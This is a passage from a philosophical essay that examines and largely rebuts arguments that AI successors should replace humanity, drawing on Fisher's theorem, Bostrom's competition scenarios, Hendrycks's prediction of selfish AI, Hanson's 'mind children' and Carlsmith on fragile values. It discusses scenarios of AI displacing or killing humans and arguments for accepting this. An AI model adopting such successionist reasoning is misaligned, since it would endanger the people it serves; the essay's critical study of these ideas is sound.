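This compares a change with its reversal. It does not imply that the possible change that releases the most heat is the most likely. A barrel of petrol would release a great deal of heat if it burned, but it can stand in a shed for years if nothing ignites it. England's theory allows for this because the probability of an outcome depends partly on how easily the system can reach it, as well as on how much energy the system dissipates along the way.

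In 2013 England used reasoning of this kind to calculate the least that it can cost something to copy itself. If a replicator makes copies at a rate *g* and the copies fall apart at a rate *δ*, the total entropy produced for each copy must be at least:

$$\Delta S \geq k \ln\!\left(\frac{g}{\delta}\right)$$

The minimum is about 6.9*k* for a replicator that copies itself a thousand times faster than it falls apart, and about 13.8*k* for one that copies itself a million times faster. Faster copying and more durable copies both raise the minimum. Replicators have to meet this minimum, but it would be a mistake to infer that meeting it is their purpose. The formula applies to tumour cells as much as to any other cells.

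Dissipative adaptation is the broader and more speculative idea that matter with a steady source of energy will, under some conditions, settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating that energy. Physicists are still working out how much of life this could explain. Even if it explained all of life, they would know more about how living things began but nothing more about whether it was good that life began.

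Another difficulty with using dissipation as a standard is that it makes a forest fire better than the forest, since the fire can release in a week the energy that trees have stored over a century. An accelerationist can reply that a civilisation will dissipate more in the long run, because it looks for new fuel when a fire would go out. That may be right, but the standard would still make civilisation good for the same reason as a forest fire, with a difference only in degree.

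### Fisher's theorem and variety

The notes borrow a second piece of science, a theorem by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher. In a simplified form, it concerns a population made up of types that each multiply at a fixed rate *r*. The faster types become more common, so the average rate rises, and it rises at a speed equal to the variance among the rates:

$$\frac{d\bar{r}}{dt} = \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

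Suppose half the cells in a tumour multiply at 1% a day and half at 3%. The average rate is 2%, and each half differs from it by one percentage point, so the variance is 0.01 squared, or 0.0001. The average rate therefore begins to rise by about 0.01 percentage points a day. If all the cells multiplied at the same rate, the average would not rise.

Verdon and bayeslord conclude that a society needs variety to adapt. They argue that central planners know too little about a complicated and changing economy to control it well, and tend to suppress variety to make their job easier, whereas markets let people try many things at once. This argument has some merit, and it does not depend on Fisher's theorem. For example, farmers who plant a single variety of potato risk losing the whole crop to one disease.

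But the theorem is about how quickly a population becomes better at multiplying, which was bad in the case of the tumour. And a world with humans and machines has more variety than a world with only machines, so someone who took the notes seriously on the value of variety would have a reason to keep humans.

### Three claims about persistence

People who link survival with goodness may be claiming that to be good is to last, that lasting is evidence of being good, or that nothing can be good unless something lasts. The examples of the tumour and the nurse count against the first claim.

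The second is sometimes true. For thousands of years, cooks in Mexico and Central America have boiled maize with lime, which makes one of its vitamins available to the body. When people elsewhere adopted maize without the lime, many who ate little else developed pellagra, which can be fatal. Nobody understood the reason until the twentieth century, but the custom's age was already good evidence that it was worth keeping.

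Centuries of use were evidence that preparing food with lime was good, because harmful ways of preparing food tend to harm the people who use them, who may then change their ways or die. Slavery also lasted for thousands of years, but the people it harmed were not the ones who could abolish it. So the survival of a practice is a sign that it is good only where bad practices of the same kind would probably have disappeared. A successor that had just defeated humanity would not have even this evidence in its favour, because it would have won only once.

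Moore allows that the more evolved may be better, and sees no fallacy in thinking so. But he argues that nobody could know this without first working out what is better and then comparing the two in detail, and that anyone who had done so would hardly need evolution as a guide. This underrates customs like boiling maize with lime, whose age was useful evidence because nobody had worked out the details. However, the cooks did not need evolution to know that health is better than disease. The custom's age was evidence about a means to health, and Moore accepts that people can learn about means from evolution.

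The third claim is the easiest to defend. If everything capable of valuing or enjoying anything died out tomorrow, there would be no more friendship or music, and no nurses to sit with the dying. An accelerationist can say that this was always the point, and that growth is good because everything else of value depends on it. Verdon and bayeslord argue that life and intelligence need new sources of energy to maintain themselves, and that most free energy lies beyond the Earth and the solar system. They regard trying to keep civilisation as it is as a recipe for catastrophe.

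Much of this is reasonable. Living things need a steady supply of energy to keep from falling apart, and a richer civilisation may be better able to deflect an asteroid. But an adult elephant needs to eat every day without needing to get any bigger, so the need for energy is not a need for growth. Growth also cannot continue indefinitely. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. If that increased by 2% a year, the time until they needed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would be:

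$$t = \frac{\ln\,(1.7\times10^{17}\,/\,2\times10^{13})}{\ln 1.02} \approx 460\ \text{years}$$

By the same calculation, they would need the entire output of the sun in about 1,540 years. After that, they would have to reach new stars ever faster, and the speed of light would eventually prevent them from keeping up. If everything of value depended on growth continuing at that rate, it could last no more than a few thousand years. More likely, good lives need enough energy and security, and growth helps until people have them.

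The precondition also depends on what is supposed to survive. Human friendships can last only if humans do, so a successor that replaced humans would not preserve those friendships, however much it grew. A museum has to raise money to look after its paintings, but a director who sold all the paintings to pay for a bigger building would have misunderstood his job. An accelerationist may answer that the successor would have paintings of its own, but then the case for the successor depends on how good those paintings are.

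## What selection keeps and what it removes

Whether a successor would have paintings of its own depends partly on whether painting helped it to spread, or at least did not hold it back. Natural selection tends to increase fitness without anyone aiming at it, but people care about many other things. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which predicts selfish AI, Dan Hendrycks complains that many successionists seem to confuse evolution with progress and goodness, and so welcome whatever evolution is tending towards. If he is right, they wrongly assume that a process that increases fitness will also produce what matters.

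### The process and its products

Suppose a furniture shop keeps the staff who sell the most and lets the others go. After a few years, most of its staff may be people who enjoy talking to strangers, because such people sell more furniture. The shop selected for sales, but the staff care about the conversation, and they keep talking to strangers outside work, where it sells nothing. If the shop moved its business online, it would no longer have a reason to employ them.

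Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, explains human desires similarly in his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*. Selection favours genes that leave more copies, so the fittest animal might seem to be one that wanted only to leave more copies of its genes. It would eat only because it needed food to reproduce, give up sweets as soon as they harmed its chances, and never use contraception. Yudkowsky thinks such a creature is possible in principle.

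He gives two reasons why humans are not like that. The first is that pursuing fitness directly takes a great deal of knowledge. Before the twentieth century, nobody had a clear concept of inclusive fitness, which takes account of the genes an individual's relatives pass on as well as those it passes on itself. The second is that animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. An animal that likes the taste of apples will eat sugar in autumn, which helps it survive the winter and breed in spring, even though it can't work out the connection. When human ancestors became able to plan, they used the ability to get more of what already felt good. Natural selection works by small changes, so it could not replace the whole system of rewards at once.

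Natural selection gave people what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire". They want sugar, friends, sex, music and the answers to puzzles, whether or not these lead to children.

In *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, a dialogue from 2008, he explains how a process without feelings could produce love. A mother's children share her genes, so genes that led mothers to love their children spread. Friendship between unrelated people was useful because friends return favours. It may seem puzzling that some people would die for a friend, since dying rarely helps anyone reproduce. Yudkowsky's answer is that people try to tell real devotion from calculation, and save their own devotion for those who seem to mean it. Someone with many true friends was therefore more formidable than someone whose allies would desert him. (The dialogue has more trouble with Gandhi, and one speaker complains that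 the explanation could account for any behaviour at all.)

None of this required natural selection to be loving. Elephants still starve once their last teeth wear out, though humans can feel pity for them. Yudkowsky argues that love had to begin somewhere, so it must first have come from something that was not love. If a loveless process can produce loving creatures, the character of a process is a poor guide to the character of what it makes.

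Love and play can be side effects of selection and still be useful. A reader commenting on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* pointed out that love is found throughout the human species and in many others, so it must have been useful itself or tied to something useful. That seems right, but selection didn't favor love for being good. Parental love spread because it kept children alive, and it would have spread just as fast if it had not been good. If children's survival stopped depending on love, selection would stop supporting it.

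The economist Robin Hanson raises a similar worry in *On Evolved Values* (2021). He thinks that even if present conditions support the values people now hold, those conditions may be hard to maintain for long. One reader was less pessimistic because natural selection also produced the instincts that people like. Their origin shows that selection can produce such instincts, but not that it will keep them.

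### Are humans still doing what selection favours?

Yudkowsky's account implies that human desires have diverged from what would maximize fitness, and writers disagree about how far. In *So aren't humans "aligned" with natural selection after all?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the gap is already wide. Sperm banks pay their donors, although a man who wanted as many descendants as possible should be willing to pay the bank. Most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children, and birth rates are falling.

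Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with different molecules. The child becomes immune to illness and lives longer, and her personality doesn't change. They expect that almost all parents would eventually accept the treatment if it proved safe and cheap. If so, parents care about their children and families but not their genes.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, a 2023 post, takes the opposing view that humans are a spectacular success by evolution's own measure. "Alignment" is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intended. There are more than ten thousand times as many humans as one would expect of a typical great ape species. And if clever animals tended to lose interest in breeding, some earlier clever species should have died out that way and left traces, perhaps the ruins of dinosaur cities,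 but nobody has found any.

Readers objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others in the same population, not large numbers as such. One reader described a gene that could spread this way while destroying the species. Suppose, with invented figures, that carriers of a gene leave 2% more surviving offspring than non-carriers, but the gene also harms the whole population, cutting every animal's surviving offspring by 10% once all of them carry it. Carriers do better than non-carriers at every stage, so the gene takes over. A previously stable population then shrinks by about 8% a generation (1.02 × 0.90 = 0.918), and a million animals fall to fewer than ten in 135 generations.

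The post's author answered that groups and species also compete, and that selection between them works against such genes. The critic replied that selection within a population is much stronger. Most biologists would probably agree with the critic on that, though the human population has still reached eight billion.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a better objection to their argument about the imagined treatment. Selection favours heritable traits, and DNA matters only because it carries them. An animal that packed extra copies of its genome into every cell would have more DNA but no more offspring. A parent who wants descendants like herself therefore wants roughly what selection favours, whatever molecules carry the resemblance. The reply still accepts the weaker claim that a creature's goals can differ from the criterion by which selection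 produced it.

That weaker claim is not enough to support the same-process argument, whichever side is right about how far human desires have drifted from fitness. If desires still match fitness closely, love and play have lasted because they were useful, and will be at risk when they stop being useful. If desires have drifted far, people already enjoy things that selection no longer supports and may in time remove. Yudkowsky thinks another billion years of natural selection might produce a creature that wants only descendants.

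### A population that stops playing

Selection can remove a valuable trait even if the trait costs very little. Suppose that playing takes time and energy that a creature could spend on reproducing. In a large population, 99% of the creatures play and 1% do not, and the non-players' numbers grow 1% faster in each generation. (These figures are invented.) If *x* is the non-players' share of the population after *t* generations, then:

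$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 1.01^{\,t}$$

The left side is the number of non-players for each player. It starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 1% a generation, so the two groups are equal when 1.01 to the power *t* reaches 99:

$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.01} \approx 462$$

After as many generations again, non-players outnumber players by 99 to 1.

| Generation | Share that does not play |
|---|---|
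| 0 | 1% |
| 231 | 9% |
| 462 | 50% |
| 693 | 91% |
| 924 | 99% |

The calculation leaves out the value of play. The result would be the same whether play was the best thing in these creatures' lives or consisted of pulling the wings off flies. Even survival counts only through its effect on reproduction. In Yudkowsky's example, steel skin would not make an organism fitter if the organism ended up with 1% less reproductive capacity.

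A smaller cost only delays the outcome. If non-players grew just 0.1% faster, they would reach half the population after about 4,600 generations.

The example assumes that the disadvantage of playing never changes, which is a lot to assume. At 25 years to a human generation, 462 generations would take about 11,500 years, roughly as long as people have farmed. Beings that copied themselves once a day would take 15 months, so a constant disadvantage is more plausible for them. The example also assumes that play is a disadvantage overall. Young rats, ravens and dolphins all play, although it uses energy and can be dangerous, so it probably helps them later.

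### Worlds with nobody to enjoy them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) describes in *The Future of Human Evolution* how competition could remove everything people value. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, which holds that evolution's past success is a good reason to expect it to keep leading somewhere desirable.

Bostrom thinks the past success is weak evidence because only beings produced by such a success can look back on it. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before anyone can wonder how it began. Anyone who does wonder must live on one of the remaining planets, and will look back on a long rise from simple cells to thinking beings. People would therefore see much the same history whether such a rise was common or extremely rare.

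Even if evolution reliably improved things for a long time, it could later make them worse. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people copy their minds into computers and make many duplicates of themselves. These "uploads" compete for work. Once the parts of a mind that do particular jobs can be separated, an upload can hire an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic. Others hire modules to put their thoughts into words, and eventually to make their personal decisions. Some uploads prefer to do these things for themselves, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out. In the end there may be only modules trading with each other, and perhaps none of them is conscious.

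Bostrom objects that this society would have enormous wealth and nobody to benefit from it. He compares its inhabitants to companies and states, which can be more complex than any one person but which most people value only for what they do for human beings. He does not object to machines as such, since he thinks a mind in silicon could matter just as much as a biological one.

In his other scenario, the workers are conscious but have no fun. The fittest way to live is constant drudgery, such as working to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure.

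People today have time for parties and football partly because they reproduce slowly and often want few children. Over the last two centuries, economies have grown faster than populations, so average incomes have risen. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and the copies would need no childhood. If nothing limited the copying, their population would grow until the average income was barely enough to live on, and an upload that spent its working hours telling jokes might not earn enough to keep running.

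Players could decline as a share of the population without declining in number. If players grew by 1% a generation and non-players by 2.01%, the shares would change exactly as in the table, but after 462 generations there would be 99 times as many players as at the start. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the non-players would have used up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives. That judgement assumes that it is a great loss when good lives that could have existed never do. Someone who cares mainly about the players who exist might be content, though Bostrom doubts that they could defend their property for ever.

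Bostrom's remedy is to change which traits selection favors. In the example, a subsidy that raised the players' growth to match the non-players' would keep them at 99% indefinitely. But a country that paid for the subsidy would tend to fall behind a rival that did not, and selection would resume between countries. He concludes that only a singleton, his term for a world order with a single highest decision-making power, could control evolution for long. A singleton might be a democratic world government or a dictatorship, and if it chose badly, no rival could correct the mistake.

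Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for assuming that this won't happen. That answers a Panglossian, but it doesn't show that a successor's life would probably be joyless.

Hendrycks adds that selection could be bad for AI successors themselves. Animals have evolved claws, shells and poisons in contests that often left neither side better off, because each side evolved to match the other. He thinks AIs under similar pressure could end up in perpetual conflict, and might suffer in it. The section on "value erosion" in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* is about the goals that people give to AI, which could lead people to lose much of what they value even without competition between AIs. An AI that was always helpful might leave people unable to do much for themselves, and one that made an ideal companion might undermine their real relationships.

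### What competition might preserve

Competition often rewards cooperation. Vampire bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for others in their group that have gone hungry. Even if those others never return the favour, a reputation for generosity may attract help from elsewhere. For help between relatives, the biologist W. D. Hamilton published a rule in 1964. Genes for helping a relative tend to spread if:

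$$rb > c$$

Here *c* is what the helper loses in offspring, *b* is what the relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the relative has to gain more than twice what the helper loses. For an exact copy *r* is 1, so any gain greater than the loss is enough.

Hendrycks expects these mechanisms to fail between AIs and people, but they give some hope that AIs would treat each other well. A society made up mostly of near-copies might be more generous to its own members than any human society has been. That would count in favour of the successors' way of life, though it would not comfort the humans they had replaced.

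Cooperation alone is not worth much, however. People who value it for its own sake usually have in mind something like loyalty or affection. In some chains of bacteria, about one cell in ten kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen, but bacteria have neither loyalty nor affection. Bostrom's unconscious modules would also work together extremely well. So a defender has to show that selection favours minds with feelings.

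Consciousness evolved in animals, probably because it helped them, though scientists disagree about how. It might help other complicated agents in the same way. If devotion spread among humans because it made them better allies, as Yudkowsky suggests, other beings that needed allies might evolve something like it.

Bostrom considers a similar hope, that art and humour might survive because successors would also need to show off. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can bear, so peahens can use it to judge his fitness, and a good joke may likewise show that the person telling it has a quick mind. But many animal displays exist to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce without mates. Successors might also have easier ways to prove their qualities, just as a borrower can show a bank his statements instead of wearing an expensive watch. Some displays, such as gang violence,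 also have little worth in themselves, and Bostrom contrasts the nightingale's song with the croak of a toad.

The bank's method is also a problem for the argument about friendship. People want devoted friends partly because they can't read each other's minds and have to guess who will stand by them. Bostrom speculates that advanced beings might scan each other's minds and commit themselves permanently to an alliance, which would let them trust each other completely without any affection. If he is right, selection would favor devotion most among beings that found each other hard to read, and highly advanced successors might not be among them.

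### Choosing something else to maximise

If fitness is the wrong quantity, successionists could choose a better one. Some people in the technology industry propose complexity, because brains and societies are complex and both seem valuable. Critics of successionism objected in 2026 that maximizing such measures would lead to absurd results.

One standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones. The results of a million coin tosses almost never have a program much shorter than the list itself, because they have no pattern to exploit. The most complex universe by this measure would be random noise. Entropy would be greatest if everything were a dispersed cloud of gas. Negative entropy, a measure of how far something is from that state, would be greatest if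 everything sat motionless at absolute zero.

People who praise complexity use it as a sign of what they value, and would not be satisfied with a complex cloud of gas. A sign can be reliable until someone pursues it for its own sake. Sweetness was a good sign of nourishing food until people learned to make sweets. Complexity may likewise be a fair sign of value in a world of forests and cities, but a bad one once powerful machines are trying to increase it.

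A defender could look for a measure that is low for both noise and simple repetition, such as the physicist Charles Bennett's logical depth. This is roughly the time a computer would need to produce something from its shortest description. Noise and repetition both take little time. A living thing would probably score highly because it is the product of billions of years of evolution, but so would the output of a very long, pointless calculation.

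Intelligence may seem safer only because no definition is exact enough to show what its maximum would be. The definition Sutton likes allows a being any goals, so the most intelligent possible being under it might want only to count grains of sand.

In 2026, one of Faggella's defenders replied to critics that potentia, a thing's power to go on existing, does not belong on their list of quantities that would be absurd to maximise. The defender, who did not claim to speak for Faggella, interprets the growth of potentia as life becoming more complex in a way that respects humans' individuality. Such growth is open-ended and keeps producing new things without trying to maximise anything, so there is no maximum that could be absurd.

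This avoids the objection, but it leaves open which new things are worth having. Evolution could go on producing new parasites without maximising anything. Requiring growth to respect individual humans would rule out some of the worst results, but it would also rule out replacing people against their will. Anyone who accepts this version of potentia has therefore given up much of the case for replacement.

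Successionists also don't have to maximise anything. Someone might get to know a wise and compassionate AI and prefer it, as a descendant, to any child they could have. That preference might be a mistake, but the example of clouds of gas would not show this, because the preference is a judgement about one particular being.

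## Whether our ancestors could have made the same complaint

According to the consistency version of the same-process argument, humans are being unfair when they want to refuse a successor, because they are glad that no earlier species refused them. This version does not depend on what natural selection tends to keep. Guillaume Verdon and bayeslord make the argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, where they write that "if every species in our evolutionary tree was scared of evolutionary forks from itself", human intelligence and civilisation would never have emerged.

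The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier hominins had as much reason to stop the rise of modern humans as humans now have to stop the rise of a successor. (Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees.)
2. People are glad that the hominins did not stop it.
3. If people are glad that others did not act on a reason, they may not act on the same reason themselves.
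4. So humans may not stop the rise of a successor.

No hominin foresaw modern humans, so the first premise has to be about what hominins would have had reason to do if they had. The answer depends on which hominins are meant. *Homo erectus*, a probable ancestor of modern humans, changed so slowly that parents always had children much like themselves, and no parent lost anything by it. The Neanderthals did lose, since they had lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years but disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans moved in. But they were mostly humanity's cousins, and contributed only about 2% of the DNA of most people outside Africa. So the hominins with a real complaint were mostly not our ancestors.

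A fork also differs from a replacement. One fork led to humans and chimpanzees, and both still exist. Verdon and bayeslord's sentence therefore supports letting a successor live beside humans better than it supports letting one replace them. The Neanderthals are the closest match for replacement, so the argument is strongest if its first premise is about them.

### Two arrivals and four standards

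A reader commenting on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines Neanderthals asking whether they would still be around today. They are not, but the reader doesn't take this as significant evidence that the world has gone much worse. What matters, in the reader's view, is whether there are still beings who want to increase welfare and are able to. A Neanderthal might have judged the matter differently. This table separates the standards that someone could use:

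| | By the interests of earlier hominins | By human values | By the successor's values | By a neutral standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of humans | Bad for those whom humans displaced | Good | Probably good, as a step towards the successor | Disputed |
| Rise of a successor | No effect, since they are extinct | Depends on the successor | Probably good | Disputed |

The "Good" under human values records people's gladness that humans arrived. For the argument to show that humans should be glad of a successor too, the cell below must also be "Good", but the Neanderthals' loss gives no reason to think it is. Someone can apply human values consistently to both arrivals and still reach different verdicts, just as a teacher can mark two essays by the same scheme and pass only one.

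The cells match under the successor's values, but that only means the successor would approve of its own arrival. They would also match under a neutral standard if both arrivals were good by that standard. In that case, the Neanderthals should have given way, and so should humans. But a defender would first have to show that the successor was good by the neutral standard, and anyone who could show that would not need the comparison with the Neanderthals.

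### Right to resist

One reply is that the Neanderthals would have been right to resist, and that people today can still be glad they failed. In 1066 the English had good reason to fight William of Normandy, who was coming to take their land. Someone today who is descended from both sides can think the English were right to fight and still be glad that William won.

This makes sense if some reasons are agent-relative, meaning that they depend on who a person is or whom they are related to. Agent-neutral reasons hold for everyone. An English farmer had an agent-relative reason to protect his daughter, which a person born nine centuries later does not have. If the Neanderthals' reason to resist was also agent-relative, people today can be glad that the Neanderthals failed without giving up their reason to protect their own children. So the third premise is false. A successor that replaced humans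 could likewise be glad that humans failed to stop it, and humans would still have been right to fight it.

The reply has limits. A reason to defend yourself against an attacker is not always a reason to stop somebody from existing, and a Neanderthal who killed peaceful, distant strangers would have been hard to justify. The reply also doesn't condemn what humans may have done to the Neanderthals. If each side is entitled to look after its own, a successor that attacked humans could claim the same entitlement. Most people would want to say the attack was wrong as well as unwelcome, and for that they need a reason that also applies to the successor.

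### Gladness after the event

Being glad of an outcome probably does not show that the choice leading to it was right, either. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives him a bad start in life, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Her son may be glad she did not wait, since otherwise he would never have existed, but most people still think she should have waited.

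Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It is a problem because her choice seems wrong even though it left nobody worse off, and philosophers disagree about how to explain that. Whatever the explanation, her son's gladness does not show that she chose well.

Everyone's gladness about the distant past has the same weakness. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people and changed who met and married whom for generations, so hardly anyone of European descent would exist without it. People of European descent can be glad to be alive without thinking the plague was good or that another would be welcome.

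In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith (2024) discusses a version of the argument with the ancient Greeks in place of hominins. People are glad that the Greeks did not force later generations to keep Greek values. But Carlsmith points out that nearly everyone is glad that the process that created them did not create someone with different values instead. If people made a horrible mistake and created a future full of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would be glad that nobody had interfered. Like a species' approval of itself, their gladness would exist whether the outcome was good or dreadful.

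A defender can answer that people are glad of medicine and music as well as their own existence, and can be glad of them even when imagining a world where they themselves were never born. That is a better kind of gladness, but it is a judgement about what humans have done. People could not make the same judgement about a successor until they knew something about what it would do.

Carlsmith suggests asking instead whether the Greeks would have been glad, after reflection, that they had left later values alone. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature. If he would have come to agree that this was wrong once someone explained why, then preventing the abolition of slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards. By this test, humans should accept a successor's values if they would come to agree with them after thinking carefully and learning the facts, but a successor's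 values might not meet that condition.

The test is hard to apply to Neanderthals, because nobody knows what they would have concluded about modern pursuits such as opera. Robin Hanson also thinks that values have changed mainly through competition, chance, and economic and technological change, and little through reasoning. Carlsmith replies that if Hanson is right, the Greeks might have been horrified by modern values however long they reflected. It would then be odd to copy their inaction, since anyone who did could expect to be horrified by the result.

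### What each arrival brought

Another answer is that the two cases differ in what the world gained. Humans brought written language, hospitals and the string quartet. A successor might bring things as good, or it might bring nothing that anyone could enjoy. The second premise doesn't establish which, so a person can welcome the arrival of humans and fear the arrival of a successor.

The defender may object that humans chose the list, and that a Neanderthal would not have missed string quartets. This is a fair warning against judging everything by human tastes, but it doesn't show that the successor would be better by some other measure.

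The two cases also differ in what prevention would involve. Neanderthals who wanted to stop modern humans would have had to drive away or kill people who already existed, whereas humans could prevent an artificial successor by not building it. Humans would not need to claim self-defence to justify that choice, any more than a couple would to justify not having a child.

The argument is stronger if all reasons are agent-neutral. Then "it would not be us" was no reason for the Neanderthals to resist, and it is no reason for humans either. Some successionists believe that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would rule out the reply about the English farmer. But the argument still needs the successor to be good by a neutral standard. If it were cruel, everyone, Neanderthal or human, would have the same reason to oppose it.

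### Hanson's descendants

Hanson thinks humans should favour an AI successor because it would be family. In his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that future AIs with human-level abilities will be "literally our descendants". He accepts that humans evolved to fear strange and powerful rivals, but calls it a huge evolutionary mistake to apply that fear to descendants.

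Hanson reaches this conclusion by using "genes" to mean whatever parts of people code for their behaviour and that of their descendants. In this sense, he says, most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA for at least the last ten thousand years. People are giving AIs a tendency to express and value laughter, love, music, law and liberty. AIs that build better AIs will tend to pass it on, so they will carry human genes in this sense.

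*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about how ideas spread, argues that Hanson misses the basic distinction between cultural and genetic descent. Either can easily occur without the other. A violin teacher passes on her way of playing to pupils who are not her children. She may be very fond of them, but she would not be making an evolutionary mistake if she stopped one of them from taking her house. Because ideas also pass between contemporaries, many of a person's "descendants" in Hanson's sense are neighbours and competitors.

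Hanson compares this to people leaving Earth for space. Someone might argue that nobody should leave, because space is so big that its inhabitants will eventually dominate Earth and perhaps kill everyone there. He thinks this is a mistake because nobody lives in space yet. Until somebody does, space dwellers are only one kind of possible descendant, and evolution gives no general reason to prefer another kind.

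He allows that hostility might make sense in one case, when people expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. With AI, that exception could cover almost everyone, since few parents can expect their grandchildren to compete with machines that think faster and copy themselves. And natural selection favours helping descendants because they carry the parents' traits, so it gives parents no general reason to prefer descendants who carry fewer of them.

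People can also choose between possible descendants without wronging any of them. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone diverts it towards another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. That person hasn't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith finds training a present-day AI more troubling, because it alters a mind that already partly exists.

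### Strangers in the family

Hanson has a second argument, which turns the complaint about a successor's values against the people who make it. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he makes three assumptions:

1. Human cultures can take very different forms.
2. Over the last 100,000 years they have changed greatly, at rates that roughly track technical and economic change.
3. Those rates will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

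Hanson infers that our descendants will soon have very different values even if nobody builds a powerful AI. If change sped up fiftyfold, someone who lived for 80 years would see as much change as 4,000 years bring at the present rate, which is a little longer than the time since Hammurabi ruled Babylon. Hanson points out that the generations would then overlap, and the younger ones would be more powerful. Older people might hope to retire on their investments, but he thinks even that is far from certain.

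The third assumption is a forecast and may be wrong, but the conclusion requires only enough time. In *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI*, Hanson asks readers to suppose that people prevent AI from ever taking control, while their descendants go on competing for millions or billions of years. He thinks it obvious that those descendants would change radically, especially once they could redesign their own bodies and brains.

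This makes trouble for anyone who objects to a successor on the ground that its values would be different:

1. A successor is unacceptable if its values differ greatly from those of people today.
2. The values of humans ten thousand years from now will differ greatly from those of people today.
3. So humans ten thousand years from now are unacceptable as successors.

Some people accept the conclusion, or say that they feel no closer to such distant humans than to machines. Most would rather reject the first premise. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, makes a similar argument against Yudkowsky and Soares. He paraphrases them as saying that you can infer little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from the fact that natural selection or training on data produced it. Natural selection produced human minds, so on that view nobody should be confident about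 what humans will want after ten thousand years of new circumstances.

But people can object to a successor for reasons other than its values. A reader commenting on *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* noticed that Hanson, in comparing the two futures, gives little weight to the fact that all humans die in one of them. Humans of the distant future will not kill anyone alive today, however peculiar they are. Hanson asks how sure people are that their descendants would spare them if change were very fast. That is worth asking, but a risk that the young will kill the old is not a reason to accept the same risk from machines.

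*Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* contains a mocking summary of Hanson's position, in which people who can't guarantee their values for the long term should be fairly relaxed about being murdered by robots within a decade. According to one reply, Hanson expects AIs to start out somewhat like humans and to keep many human features as they become strange, and earlier humans would not endorse the drift of values either. If so, the drift is a second thing to worry about, and people still have reason to prevent the murders.

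### How different are human hearts?

Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, asks how far the objection about values would go if people applied it to each other. By "atheism" he means mistrust. Yudkowsky does not trust nature or intelligence to produce a good future by themselves, but he has some trust in human hearts, and Carlsmith asks why he should trust them.

Yudkowsky's mistrust of AI comes partly from his claim that value is fragile. He thinks removing one ingredient of value can make the rest worthless. For example, beings who could not get bored might spend eternity repeating one perfect experience. A small difference in values may not matter in ordinary life, where people have limited power and good things tend to occur together, but it may matter enormously once something powerful pursues one set of values as far as it can.

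Here is an example with invented numbers. Ruth cares only about pleasure, *p*. Omar cares about pleasure and variety, *v*, and neither is any good to him without the other:

$$U_{\text{Ruth}} = p,\qquad U_{\text{Omar}} = p \times v$$

Ruth and Omar agree about most things. Both prefer a holiday with 6 units of pleasure and 5 of variety to an evening at home with 3 of each. But they would disagree about how to arrange a whole world with 100 units to divide between pleasure and variety. Ruth would put all 100 into pleasure, which scores 100 for her and 0 for Omar. Omar would divide them equally, which scores 2,500 for him, the most he can get, and 50 for Ruth.

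Ruth's ideal world is therefore worthless to Omar, even though they would happily go on holiday together. But this is only because Omar multiplies pleasure by variety. If he added them instead, Ruth's world would score 100 for him, as much as any other. Carlsmith likewise says that the case for fragility needs a better account of when and why two similar sets of values diverge. He cites Katja Grace, who compares value to the human face. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but computers that learn to draw faces almost never leave out the nose.

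If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests, though, many humans' values could also lead to a nearly worthless future. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with repeated bliss, or with perfect experiences inside a simulation, and Yudkowsky treats futures like these as nearly worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, agree about most charities with negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, which brings them into conflict with others who want the same for their own.

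Carlsmith says nobody has yet properly defended the convenient hypothesis that people would agree if they reflected for long enough. Yudkowsky says that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad values, so he expects an AI's values to drift as it reflects. Carlsmith asks why human values would not drift as well. Someone who consistently mistrusted values that might drift would not trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves after they had read a book or fallen in love.

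Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many humans would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser would. But he also thinks it unwise to judge others by what they would do with unlimited power. People have never shared a single set of values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and elections stop any one of them from gaining that much power.

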